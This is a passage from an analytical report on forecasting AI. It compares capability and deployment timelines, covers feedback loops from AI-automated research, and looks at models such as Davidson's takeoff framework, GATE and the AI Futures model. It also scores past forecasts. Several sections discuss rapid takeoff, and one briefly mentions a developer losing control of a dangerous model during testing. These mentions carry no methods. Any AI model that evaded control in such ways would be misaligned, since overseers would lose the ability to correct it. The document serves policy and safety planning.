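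Asking researchers how much faster they work doesn't easily solve the problem, because programmers in METR's first trial estimated this incorrectly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier risk report, also criticizes Anthropic's argument for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

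If AI makes research faster, the research produces better AI, which makes research faster still. Whether this leads to ever faster progress depends on how much of each gain carries over to the next round. Cunningham and colleagues call progress self-sustaining if it would keep accelerating without any growth in human staff, compute or other outside inputs. Their condition for this is

r × s × k > 1

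Here r is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. The proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is s, and k is the number of index points a model gains when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e, about 2.7.

They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set k at 6.5, based on the relationship between compute and scores on Epoch's index. The product therefore exceeds one if s is above 1/6.5, about 0.15. To reach that threshold, a new model that scores one point higher than the last would have to make research about 15% more productive.

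To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. They assume that AI gave no clear benefit in February 2025, when the best Claude model scored 16 points lower than Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, and say the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

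A loop below the threshold can still amplify gains substantially. At 9% a point, the product is about 0.56, so a 1% improvement in methods leads to a further 0.56%, then another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. In this model, any outside increase in research effort eventually has more than twice the effect it would have without AI's help.

The conclusion is also sensitive to the inputs. If AI gave no benefit over the first eight points and a fourfold benefit over the last eight, the recent gain would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure would make r 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. If staff are only twice as productive, however, the gain is about 4% a point and the product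 falls to 0.28. Cunningham and colleagues present the calculation as very rough and expect the gain per point to be increasing, so it would be a mistake to use their result as a forecast for 2028.

Even a self-sustaining loop might last only a short time. If AI improves some parts of model training but not others, the neglected parts limit overall progress. Suppose two steps each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total compute needed falls to 50.5% of the original, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Some improvements also have a maximum. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most become twice as fast. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

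The loop might also improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Models could improve very fast at software and mathematics while remaining mediocre at work whose results are hard to check. A forecaster who sees a sudden jump in scores on research benchmarks should therefore bring forward her date for automated programming by more than her date for automated accounting, unless scores on accounting tests rise as well.

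### Progress without customers

A developer can use a model for research on the day it finishes training, whether or not the model is ever released. This use doesn't require sales contracts, product design or customers who reorganize their work. The researchers know the technology well, already have the data and tools, and work for the company that decides how to use the model. Most of the delays that slow diffusion elsewhere are therefore short or absent, and the results of the research should appear in the next model within months.

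Forecasters who rely on public adoption statistics, such as surveys of firms, can miss rapid growth in AI developers' use of their own models. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less. During roughly the same period, the share of US firms that used AI rose by only a few percentage points.

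Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains. They suggest that forecasters should revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Whether Anthropic has reached that threshold depends on what "substantially automates" means. By the company's own index, it is about halfway there if the term means that AI leads the work, and far past the threshold if it means that AI at least collaborates. Sarma and colleagues also point out that competition and possible regulation may make individual companies reluctant to publish such measures, and that outsiders inferring them from indirect signs would get much worse estimates.

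Over several years, this route does depend on customers or investors. Agents and experiments both need chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many better methods give their full benefit only in larger training runs. In an extreme version of their model, capability stops improving at some point unless training compute grows, however good the methods become. A developer whose public sales stalled could continue on its savings and existing chips, but would eventually need investors who still expected sales to resume.

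Revenue can also strengthen the research loop by paying for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues left this effect out of their estimate, partly because it acts more slowly, but their equations allow a rough calculation. They report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, while the best models have gained about 14 points a year on Epoch's index. If better models caused all of that growth and developers' compute budgets grew at the same rate, each point would raise the budget by about 8%, and the revenue loop would have a strength of about 0.51. Adding the 0.56 from AI-assisted research gives 1.07, just above the threshold, although neither is enough alone. If better models caused only half of the revenue growth, the total would be 0.82, below the threshold. The inputs are too uncertain to determine which side of the threshold the true total is on. On the higher estimate,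 a long halt in public deployment could keep AI research from becoming self-sustaining by reducing revenue, even if every developer continued to use its best models internally.

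## Choosing between separate, conditional and joint forecasts

A feedback loop close to the self-sustaining threshold could greatly shift a forecast date in 2032 but barely shift one next spring, so forecasters need a way to decide when to include it. They can make separate forecasts, extending the capability and adoption trends independently and linking them only at the end. They can make conditional forecasts, giving a different date for each decision that might change the trend. Or they can build a joint model, in which capability, deployment and investment affect one another.

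### Linking two forecasts

Separate forecasts are the easiest to check later, but someone still has to combine them. Take the forecaster who wants to know whether half of small German firms will rely on AI tax software by 2036. She gives a 50% chance that software matches accountants on the test by the end of 2028, 30% that it does so in the three years after that, and 20% that it takes longer. If she puts the chance of reaching half of firms by 2036 at 60%, 35% and 5% in these cases, the overall chance is

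0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 41.5%

Adding a typical lag of eight years to 2028 gives an estimate of about 50%, which is too high because the test date is more likely to be many years late than many years early.

This method is sound if deployment depends on capability and not the reverse. If poor sales in 2027 would also delay the test, the 50% she started with is wrong.

A conditional forecast is better when one identifiable decision could change the trend, such as a cap on training compute. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a projected date moves under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. They think decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because a bare probability doesn't show what their own choices would change. A conditional forecast can still use a simple trend line, as long as the forecaster estimates a new slope for each scenario.

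A joint forecast is worth the extra effort when capability and deployment repeatedly affect each other. For example, a cap on compute might weaken the next AI model, which would then sell less and leave less money to develop its successor, and this cycle could continue for several years.

### A small model of spending and revenue

Suppose a developer's algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing as the year before. If its spending also triples every year, effective compute grows 3 × 1.4 × 3 = 12.6-fold a year, or about 2,000-fold in three years. Anyone who extends a capability trend makes some such assumption about spending, usually without stating it.

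If spending instead follows revenue, which grows threefold in the first year, twofold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, it ends up 9 times as high instead of 27, and effective compute rises about 670-fold. The developer would have reached this level five months earlier if spending had kept tripling (ln 3 / ln 12.6 = 0.43 years). Reaching 2,000-fold takes about seven more months, because effective compute is now growing only 6.3-fold a year.

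If revenue and spending continue to grow 1.5-fold a year, effective compute rises about 170,000-fold in six years instead of 4 million-fold, and the developer is 15 months behind. In the table, only one assumption changes at a time. Each gap is calculated using the faster growth rate, as in the five-month figure.

| Assumption | Gap after three years | Gap after six years |
|---|---|---|
| The example as described | 5 months | 15 months |
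| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 4 months | 10 months |
| Revenue stops growing after the second year | 7 months | 23 months |
| Slower compute growth slows algorithms in proportion | 9 months | 27 months |
| Investors pay 70% of the budget at first and triple their share of spending every year regardless of sales | 1 month | 2 months |

Hardware prices make little difference because cheaper chips help the developer in both cases, but financing makes a large difference. In the last row, investors would be paying 98% of the budget by the sixth year, after five years of disappointing sales growth. Few investors would do this, so a forecaster should use this row only for dates close enough that developers have already raised the money.

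How much such gaps matter depends on the size of the other uncertainties. METR's confidence interval for a single model moved the forecast date of a month-long time horizon by nine months, and the choice of trend line moved it by 17. A five-month gap is hard to notice beside errors of that size, but a gap of 15 to 27 months is not. On these numbers, a forecaster can usually ignore revenue when looking three years ahead, but not six.

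So far, revenue growth has been an assumption. In a joint model it has to depend on capability. Let e be the percentage by which revenue rises when effective compute rises by 1%, and let spending follow revenue at once. If a is the combined yearly growth of algorithms and hardware on a logarithmic scale, effective compute grows at

g = a / (1 − e)

With a = ln(3 × 1.4) and e = 0.43, effective compute grows 12.6-fold a year and spending triples, as in the simple forecast. The two methods give the same answer as long as nothing changes, so a good fit to past data can't show that the feedback is absent.

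They differ once something does change. If algorithmic efficiency starts to grow only twofold a year, a forecaster who still expects spending to triple predicts 8.4-fold growth. In the joint model, the weaker models earn less, spending grows only 2.2-fold, and effective compute grows 6.2-fold. After three years the totals are about 590-fold and 230-fold. A joint model is therefore most useful for working out the consequences of a break in the trend. (If e reached 1, the formula would give infinite growth, which is a sign that some limit outside the model would have to take over.)

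### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson, who worked at Open Philanthropy, built the first widely discussed joint model on Cotra's biological anchors. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. He calls the length of this period the takeoff speed. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organizations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized them.

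Davidson starts with a distance. His best guess is that the more capable AI needs 10³⁶ operations of training compute with the methods of 2020, and the less capable one 10³², a gap of four orders of magnitude. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.) He considers anything from one to eight plausible. The speed comes from

effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

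so the growth rates of the three terms add up. In a simple version with human effort only, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and crossing the gap takes eight years.

The full model adds the help that AI gives. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labor and effective compute, and the results determine how much capital, compute and automation are available in the next step. If AI automates a share x of tasks, output is multiplied by a factor ranging from 1/(1 − x), if AI only matches the people it replaces, to 1/(1 − x)³, if the supply of AI is unlimited. Automating half of the tasks multiplies output by 2 to 8.

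With Davidson's best guesses, takeoff lasts about 12 years if nobody uses AI to automate anything and about 5 years if they do. He describes the simple eight-year version as a world in which people build AI systems but only demonstrate them. The difference between 12 and 5 years shows that, in this model, capability depends heavily on deployment.

But Davidson doesn't forecast deployment separately. He assumes no lag between developing AI and using it, so AI immediately does whatever it could profitably do. He also doesn't derive investment from sales or from what investors want. Once AI can automate 6% of tasks, he assumes the world will "wake up", and annual growth in spending on hardware research jumps from about 4% to 17%. Davidson calls such assumptions "hacky". They make the model much more informative about AI-assisted research than about customers.

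When Davidson varied the inputs over thousands of runs, the median takeoff was 2.9 years, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043. The shorter description gives 3.6 years and 2045, presumably from different settings. The training requirement affected takeoff speed more than any other input. Lowering its median from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ operations moved the automation date to 2034 and shortened takeoff to 1.7 years.

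If the final requirement stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but makes it end at an earlier date, because AI that can do 20% of tasks arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research. A forecaster who reads "slow takeoff" as "late" would wrongly expect a wider gap to delay the end.

Davidson's model shows how quickly a forecast's inputs can go out of date. It assumed that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years. Davidson called this conservative and thought a faster rate could bring the date forward by two to five years. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency triples every year, which would mean it doubles in under eight months.

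### How investment works in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), by Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea and colleagues, replaces the moment of waking up with a continuous choice about how much to invest. Epoch AI describes the model's core as an automation feedback loop, which runs through three modules.

In the first, investment buys computing power. If Q is the stock of chips measured in operations per year, H is the computing power a dollar buys and I is effective investment, then

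dQ/dt = I × H − 0.3 × Q

because about 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Multiplying Q by software efficiency gives effective compute. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware helps only with new purchases. Rapid expansion also costs disproportionately more, since factories take years to build. If purchases stopped completely, the stock of chips would shrink by about a quarter in a year, but effective compute would still more than double if software efficiency continued to triple. A forecaster who saw capability rising after an investment crash might therefore wrongly conclude that the crash didn't matter.

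The second module uses effective compute to calculate the share of tasks that AI automates. The share stays at its initial level until compute reaches a threshold, then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute until it reaches 100%. Suppose that AI already does 5% of tasks, that full automation needs 10³⁶ operations, and that the threshold is four orders of magnitude lower, at 10³². A system trained with 10³⁴ operations is halfway between the two on a log scale, so it can do 5% + 95% × ½, or about 53%, of tasks. If the threshold is instead eight orders of magnitude below the requirement for full automation, the same system can do 76%. A system trained with 10³⁰ operations can do 5% of tasks with the first threshold and 29% with the second.

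This gap is the main input determining whether automation comes suddenly or gradually. Nobody has measured it, and in the example it changes the share of tasks that the same system can do by 23 or 24 percentage points. Extra computing during use can partly replace training. If every 100-fold increase in computing during use is worth a 10-fold increase in training, a system trained with 10³⁴ operations could match the capability of one trained with 10³⁵. But each use would then be more expensive, so the system might be able to do a task only at a price nobody would pay.

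In the third module, people and AI perform the economy's tasks, and their work combines with capital and a fixed resource such as land to produce output. Tasks are complements, so those that only people can do limit how much the rest can contribute. An imaginary social planner divides output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital to give a typical household the most valuable consumption over time. More automation makes further investment more attractive and provides more resources for it.

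The planner is the least realistic part. Real companies capture only some of the benefits of their research, so they spend less on it than a planner would. The baseline planner also knows in advance that AI will eventually automate everything. Erdil and colleagues offer two optional settings to correct for these problems, one in which the planner undervalues research and another in which it thinks automation might stall partway and learns the truth only as larger models appear. Both settings reduce or delay investment. This is a plausible account of how doubts about deployment could slow capability, but the size of the effect depends on the doubts the user enters.

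The model's nine authors include the three founders of Mechanize, whose essay on a fixed path gave no dates. Readers who want dates from them can use the model, in which the pace depends on how much people choose to save and invest.

### The AI Futures model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) models AI research itself in three stages. AI first automates coding, then "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments to run), and finally improves toward superintelligence. More effective compute produces better AI researchers, which raise software efficiency and so add to effective compute.

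Let m be the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and let β measure how much harder new ideas become to find. If m is larger than β, research taste alone is enough to sustain this loop until it reaches some physical limit. Progress can still be very fast if m is smaller.

The AI Futures Project's previous model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years earlier than this one. The project attributes much of the change to lower expectations of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding. This matters when deciding whether to model internal deployment, because it shows how sensitive the predicted date is to assumptions about that feedback.

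An even more important assumption is whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before. The parameter mentioned earlier controls this, and changing it can move the date of the automated coder by about two decades. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the model's sensitivity to it. In a simplified version where the first doubling takes 131 days, ten doublings take 3.6 years if the pace stays constant, 2.3 years if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 5.7 years if each takes 10% more. After only two doublings, the fast and slow cases are less than a month apart, so recent data can hardly distinguish them.

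METR notes that the AI Futures model has 33 parameters, and offers an alternative with eight. A detailed model can be more accurate, but it is harder to understand and more likely to fit noise in the data. The simpler model is probably the better starting point for someone who only wants a date, but studying the effects of a shortage of chips or research ideas requires more detail.

The three joint models leave different things outside the loop.

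| Model | Given from outside | How deployment enters |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Population, general productivity, compute needed for full automation, the spending response | Firms use AI as soon as it is capable and cheap enough |
| *GATE* | Growth of the human workforce, general productivity, compute needed for full automation | The planner uses AI wherever it pays, and output funds investment |
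| AI Futures Project | Future compute and human research staff | Developers use AI in their own research |

None of these models includes the slow reorganization of firms that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They model capability and investment jointly but represent deployment very simply, so their results on economic growth deserve less trust than their results on research.

### Dates that assume nobody slows down

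A date from the AI Futures model is conditional on progress running as fast as is technically feasible. The model's three stages describe how quickly research could go with a given amount of compute. They don't include a law that forbids the next training run, or a developer that decides not to use a better model it already has. Davidson's estimates have a similar condition. He allows for ordinary testing and gradual release, but not for an unusually large effort to slow down out of caution, such as delaying deployment by more than six months.

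A feasible date is useful to someone who has to prepare for the earliest plausible arrival. It is a prediction of what will happen only if the chance of a slowdown is negligible, which would be hard to argue after the pauses of 2026.

To convert such a date into an unconditional forecast, a forecaster needs to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how that likelihood depends on the pace of progress. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2029 if nobody slows down, and a forecaster sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay its arrival past that date. If slowdowns are equally likely whether progress is fast or slow, the unconditional chance is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. But governments and developers are more likely to act when capability is advancing quickly. In the extreme case, where every slowdown occurs in a world that would otherwise have had an automated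 coder by the end of 2029, the chance is 50% − 30%, or 20%.

The true figure is presumably between the two. The developers that paused in 2026 mostly did so after incidents with their most capable models, which suggests that fast progress makes restraint more likely. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of a slowdown separately for fast and slow progress, instead of applying one discount to the whole forecast.

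### Whether laboratories can pull ahead of the economy

The choice of model also depends on what happens as AI approaches and passes human level, which is disputed. Sarma and colleagues describe the dispute as being about how closely capability and deployment stay linked.

People who expect a gradual takeoff, such as the researcher Paul Christiano, mostly expect a close link between AI capabilities and deployment. They think AI will speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically. Companies will sell the systems developed at each stage, and the economic effects will be visible before the next large advance. By Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. Even that growth would be obvious and faster than any in history.

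People who expect a rapid takeoff think AI capabilities could advance much faster than deployment. If AI automates most AI research, years of progress might take months inside a laboratory while the rest of the economy still uses older models. Outsiders would learn how capable the new systems were only when the developer released them or something went wrong. Others expect shortages of data, hardware or ideas to limit progress even if AI does all the research.

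People who agree on when human-level AI will arrive can disagree about how fast takeoff will be. As Sarma and colleagues point out, someone can expect human-level AI within a few years and gradual progress after that.

They also suggest that Davidson's model brings the gradual and rapid positions closer together, because in many of its runs AI has already transformed the world before it reaches human level. In the median results, world output doubles every 8.4 years when full automation is five years away, and every 2.4 years when it is two years away. But Davidson assumed that firms deploy AI without delay, and he warns that this almost certainly makes the growth rates too high. Because he built the close link between capability and deployment into the model, the model can't be evidence for it.

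Davidson's view is closer to the rapid side on this point. He expects short lags in AI research and chip production, where developers face fewer regulations and don't have to win over customers, and longer lags elsewhere. He thinks AI that could overpower humanity might exist before AI actually adds $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

Internal use at OpenAI and Anthropic grew much faster than adoption by other firms, which is some evidence that the link can loosen. It is weaker evidence that the link can break for long, because a laboratory that pulled ahead would eventually need more money from investors or customers. But a laboratory could show its progress to investors privately, so the public might see little of it even if the laboratory still depended on outside money.

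In the meantime, the two views require different data. If the link is close, revenue and adoption figures help to forecast capability. If it isn't, those figures could change little while capability rises quickly, and the forecaster needs measures of how much research AI does inside the companies. Because these measures are scarce, she should extend her range to earlier dates instead of treating flat economic statistics as a sign of slow progress.

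### Matching the forecast to the decision

Whether a forecast is good enough depends on the decision it informs. Security measures usually have to be based on capability rather than deployment. As Sarma and colleagues put it, a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if it isn't yet on sale. Thieves could steal it, or its developer could lose control of it during testing. Officials therefore need access to models before release, and they should plan for the early end of the forecast range, since building a testing program too soon does much less harm than building it too late. But whether a new model helps attackers more than defenders also depends on practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting materials and equipment.

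Labor policy can follow deployment more closely, because AI models put people out of work only when they are used. Governments can watch employment, wages and productivity and increase support as these change. If they acted on a capability date alone, they could retrain people ten years too early or for the wrong occupations.

But governments can only respond to job losses with programs that already exist. Sarma and colleagues note that better unemployment insurance and retraining programs take years of legislative and administrative work. If this work takes four years and a forecaster sees a 20% chance of large job losses by 2031, waiting for the first bad employment figures would risk leaving many workers without help. Governments should therefore prepare the programs based on the forecast and wait for employment data only before making payments. If AI automated a wide range of office work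 within a year or two, even a well-prepared program might be too slow, so the chance of a rapid takeoff matters for labor policy as well.

Some decisions can be made without a forecast date. Support for basic research and for technical expertise in government takes years to produce results and is useful on almost any timeline. Stopping and restarting it whenever forecasts change would lose much of the benefit.

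The time spans in the table are judgments based on the small model above. They should be shorter if developers start to depend more on sales, or if AI takes over research faster than expected.

| Decision | Time span | Strength of feedback | Form of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and securing the next models | Up to two years | Weak from sales, possibly strong from internal use | Separate capability forecast, planned around its early end |
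| Buying AI software for a firm | Up to two years | Weak | Separate deployment forecast, based on trials and on firms' plans |
| Capping training compute or requiring a pause | One to five years | Moderate, and stronger the longer the measure lasts | Conditional capability forecasts with and without the measure |
| Building power stations and chip factories | Five to ten years | Strong, because demand, revenue and compute affect one another | Joint model, run with several sets of inputs |
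| Preparing unemployment insurance and retraining | Three to ten years | Moderate to strong | Conditional deployment forecasts for fast and slow takeoff |
| Paying out that support | Months | Weak | Current data on jobs and wages, with a short deployment forecast |

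## Comparing past forecasts with outcomes

Reviewers should check the capability and deployment parts of any forecast separately, because errors in the two can cancel. Suppose a forecaster expects that by some date AI will be able to do 40% of an industry's tasks and 30% of firms will use it. If those firms use AI for everything it can do, it will do 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the work. When the date arrives, AI can do 60% of the tasks but only 15% of firms use it, so it does 9% of the work. The forecast for the total is only a third too high, even though the forecast for adoption was twice the actual figure and the forecast for capability was two-thirds of it.

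If she checks only the total, she will probably keep her method. For a later date, she might forecast that AI can do 80% of tasks and that 50% of firms will use it, which gives 40% of the work. If adoption is again half of what she expected, 25% of firms use AI. Because AI can't do more than 100% of the tasks, it does at most 25% of the work. Her low capability forecast no longer makes up for her high adoption forecast, and her total is at least 60% too high.

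### Scoring numbers, probabilities and ranges

For a forecast of a quantity, a convenient measure of error is

ln(forecast / outcome)

This error is zero for a perfect forecast and positive for one that was too high. In the first example, it is −0.41 for capability, +0.69 for adoption and +0.29 for the total. The capability and adoption errors add up to the total, so a scorer can see how much they cancel. The formula works well for revenue or time horizons but badly for test scores near 100%. Someone who forecasts 90% when the outcome is 99% has an error of only −0.10, although she expected ten times as many failures as occurred.

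Forecasters usually score predictions of yes-or-no events with the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives an example from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance to the outcome that occurred, in which AI reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. AI experts gave it 8.6%. Their Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, which are very poor, but events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen, so judging a forecaster's probabilities takes many questions.

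When forecasters give a range, we can count how often the outcome falls inside it. If the range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, about half of all outcomes should fall inside.

Any of these scores is more informative when compared with the score of a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. On the 38 tournament questions that had resolved, individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. The group's median forecast did much better than individuals, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suits simple rules. When forecasters can see a market price, copying it is another simple rule. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 entrants on ForecastBench, a test of how well AI models forecast, and found none that clearly beat the market prices they were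 given.

### Expert forecasts of capability

Participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated scores on three benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The experts had assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the actual outcomes, and the superforecasters had assigned 9%, 7% and 20%.

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organizations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set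 of problems, reaching the level forecast for 2030 about five years early.

The error looks smaller when we count problems. A commenter on the institute's post notes that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The question also counts the highest score on any set, so a lucky result can raise the outcome but an unlucky one can't lower it. A model that solves such problems 20% of the time would get at least five out of 15 in about 16% of attempts, and the best of five independent attempts would reach that score 59% of the time. The experts still seem to have expected too little progress, but the gap between 14% and 33% may overstate their error.

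In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so models had made most of the expected gain within weeks. The experts had expected horizons to double about every seven months. If 80% horizons had instead doubled every 131 days, the rate METR had already published for 50% horizons, they would have reached about 5.8 hours by the end of the year, well above the experts' forecast.

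The panel did better on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The median expert forecast a best score of 31% at the end of 2025, with a 50% range from 23% to 41%. Epoch AI puts the actual figure at 40.7%, just inside the range. The experts forecast 75% for the end of 2030. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier. The panel's question excludes that tier, but scores on the easier tiers have very probably passed 75% already. However, Epoch AI corrected many of the problems in June 2026, so the panel's organizers have to decide whether scores on the new version count.

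Scoring each part of a capability forecast separately can show where it went wrong. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of Cotra's biological-anchors model and Davidson's model. Both models were close on how much developers would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. But they had algorithmic efficiency growing by about 30% a year, when it actually grew by about 200%. Over five years, that is a 3.7-fold gain instead of a 243-fold gain, so this error alone would make a forecast of effective compute too low by a factor of about 65. Alexander traces Cotra's number mainly to one paper on AlexNet, an old image-recognition network. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task by then, and methods improve much faster on hard tasks.

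### The grading of AI 2027

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who expected much faster progress than most experts, overestimated the pace. Their scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how AI might develop until the end of 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first months with what happened. The project calculated the actual pace of progress as a share of the predicted pace for each numerical prediction, and the combined result was about 65%.

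The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was one of the larger misses. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted.

The project uses the multiplier to revise its dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Because the project also expects training compute to grow more slowly, its adjusted estimate is mid-2028 to mid-2030.

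The multiplier depends on how one averages. The project averaged categories of prediction, which gives a lower number than averaging the 15 individual predictions (mean 0.75, median 0.84). Seven of the 15 are about compute, which grew mostly on schedule. The project prefers the lower number because it is more uncertain about what a given amount of compute can achieve than about the compute itself. This is reasonable, but the project made that judgment after seeing the results.

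Mistakes in the original forecast also make scoring harder. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the AI Futures Project's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the project published, which contained an error. The project's prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research also scored badly, mostly because it started from the wrong level. In a reply to a reader, the project explained that it had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025 because METR's first trial with programmers hadn't come out when it wrote the scenario. Its later estimate of the speedup at the end of 2025 was roughly what it had originally assumed for the start of the year.

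On deployment, the scenario slightly underestimated OpenAI's annualized revenue, which reached about $20 billion rather than the predicted $18 billion, and expected the company's valuation to reach $500 billion about four months earlier than it did. In a later exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders says that revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario.

The project graded its own predictions, which matters most for those it made in words. It judged most of these to be on pace, and some were precise enough to be proved wrong. For example, the scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the project now estimates a lead of zero to two months. But the scenario also predicted that developers would update their models "frequently", which the project counts as correct. A reader who had understood this to mean daily or weekly retraining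 gave the prediction a B or B-minus.

### Radiologists, driverless cars and company plans

Hinton's 2016 remark combined a forecast of AI's capability in radiology by 2021 with advice to stop training radiologists. The advice was clearly premature, since forecasters still expect the profession to grow. The capability forecast is hard to score because Hinton didn't name a test, and reading scans is only part of the job.

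Early predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive were also forecasts of both capability and deployment. According to Ipsos' *Future of Mobility* (2022), 42% of consumers expected fully autonomous cars able to handle all local roads and conditions to exist by 2025. World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that the first autonomous vehicles are on the roads but that large-scale rollout will be slower than people once expected. The consumers were wrong about capability first, because driving on any road in any weather would be a new capability, and the driverless taxis of 2025 still worked only under limited conditions. Commentators often treat the delay as a failure to forecast deployment instead.

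Murphy and colleagues estimate that driverless cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. The panel's experts expect 7% in 2027 and 20% in 2030, while the superforecasters expect 2% and 8%. To reach 7% in three years, the share would have to roughly triple every year. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run the panel, explains his own numbers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He assumed the share would double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. He suspects the experts paid too little attention to manufacturing and to the need to satisfy regulators city by city. The 2027 result will be a good test of whether AI experts overestimate deployment, because the two groups' forecasts are so far apart.

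Most of the panel's adoption forecasts can't be checked until 2027 or later. One exception was the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2025. The median expert answered 4%, after seeing an estimate of 2% for September 2024. Researchers later revised that series and now estimate 4.1% for November 2024. The experts had expected use to double, but on the revised figures their forecast implies no growth.

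Suppose the final figure for 2025 is 6%. The level the experts forecast would then be a third too low, but the growth they expected, 100%, would be about twice the actual 46%. The same forecast could be cited to show that experts underestimate adoption or that they overestimate it. A scorer should therefore report both errors and keep a copy of the data that forecasters saw.

Companies also misjudge demand for their own products, in both directions. Clubic's *'It surprised us'* (2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic's revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, while the company had planned capacity for tenfold growth. At those rates, demand tripled over the quarter when the plan allowed for 1.8-fold growth, so it ended the quarter about 70% above plan. But ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users later than OpenAI had planned.

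A company's plans aren't necessarily its best guesses. It may set a high user target to motivate staff, and plan its computing capacity cautiously because unused chips are expensive. The plans are still useful for scoring if the company makes the same kind each year, because an outsider can then learn how far results usually differ from them.

### Is capability underestimated and deployment overestimated?

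Many people who follow AI believe that forecasters underestimate how fast capabilities will improve and overestimate how fast they will be deployed. Patel has said, roughly, that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. A fair test would have the same people forecast both capability and deployment over the same period, on questions chosen in advance.

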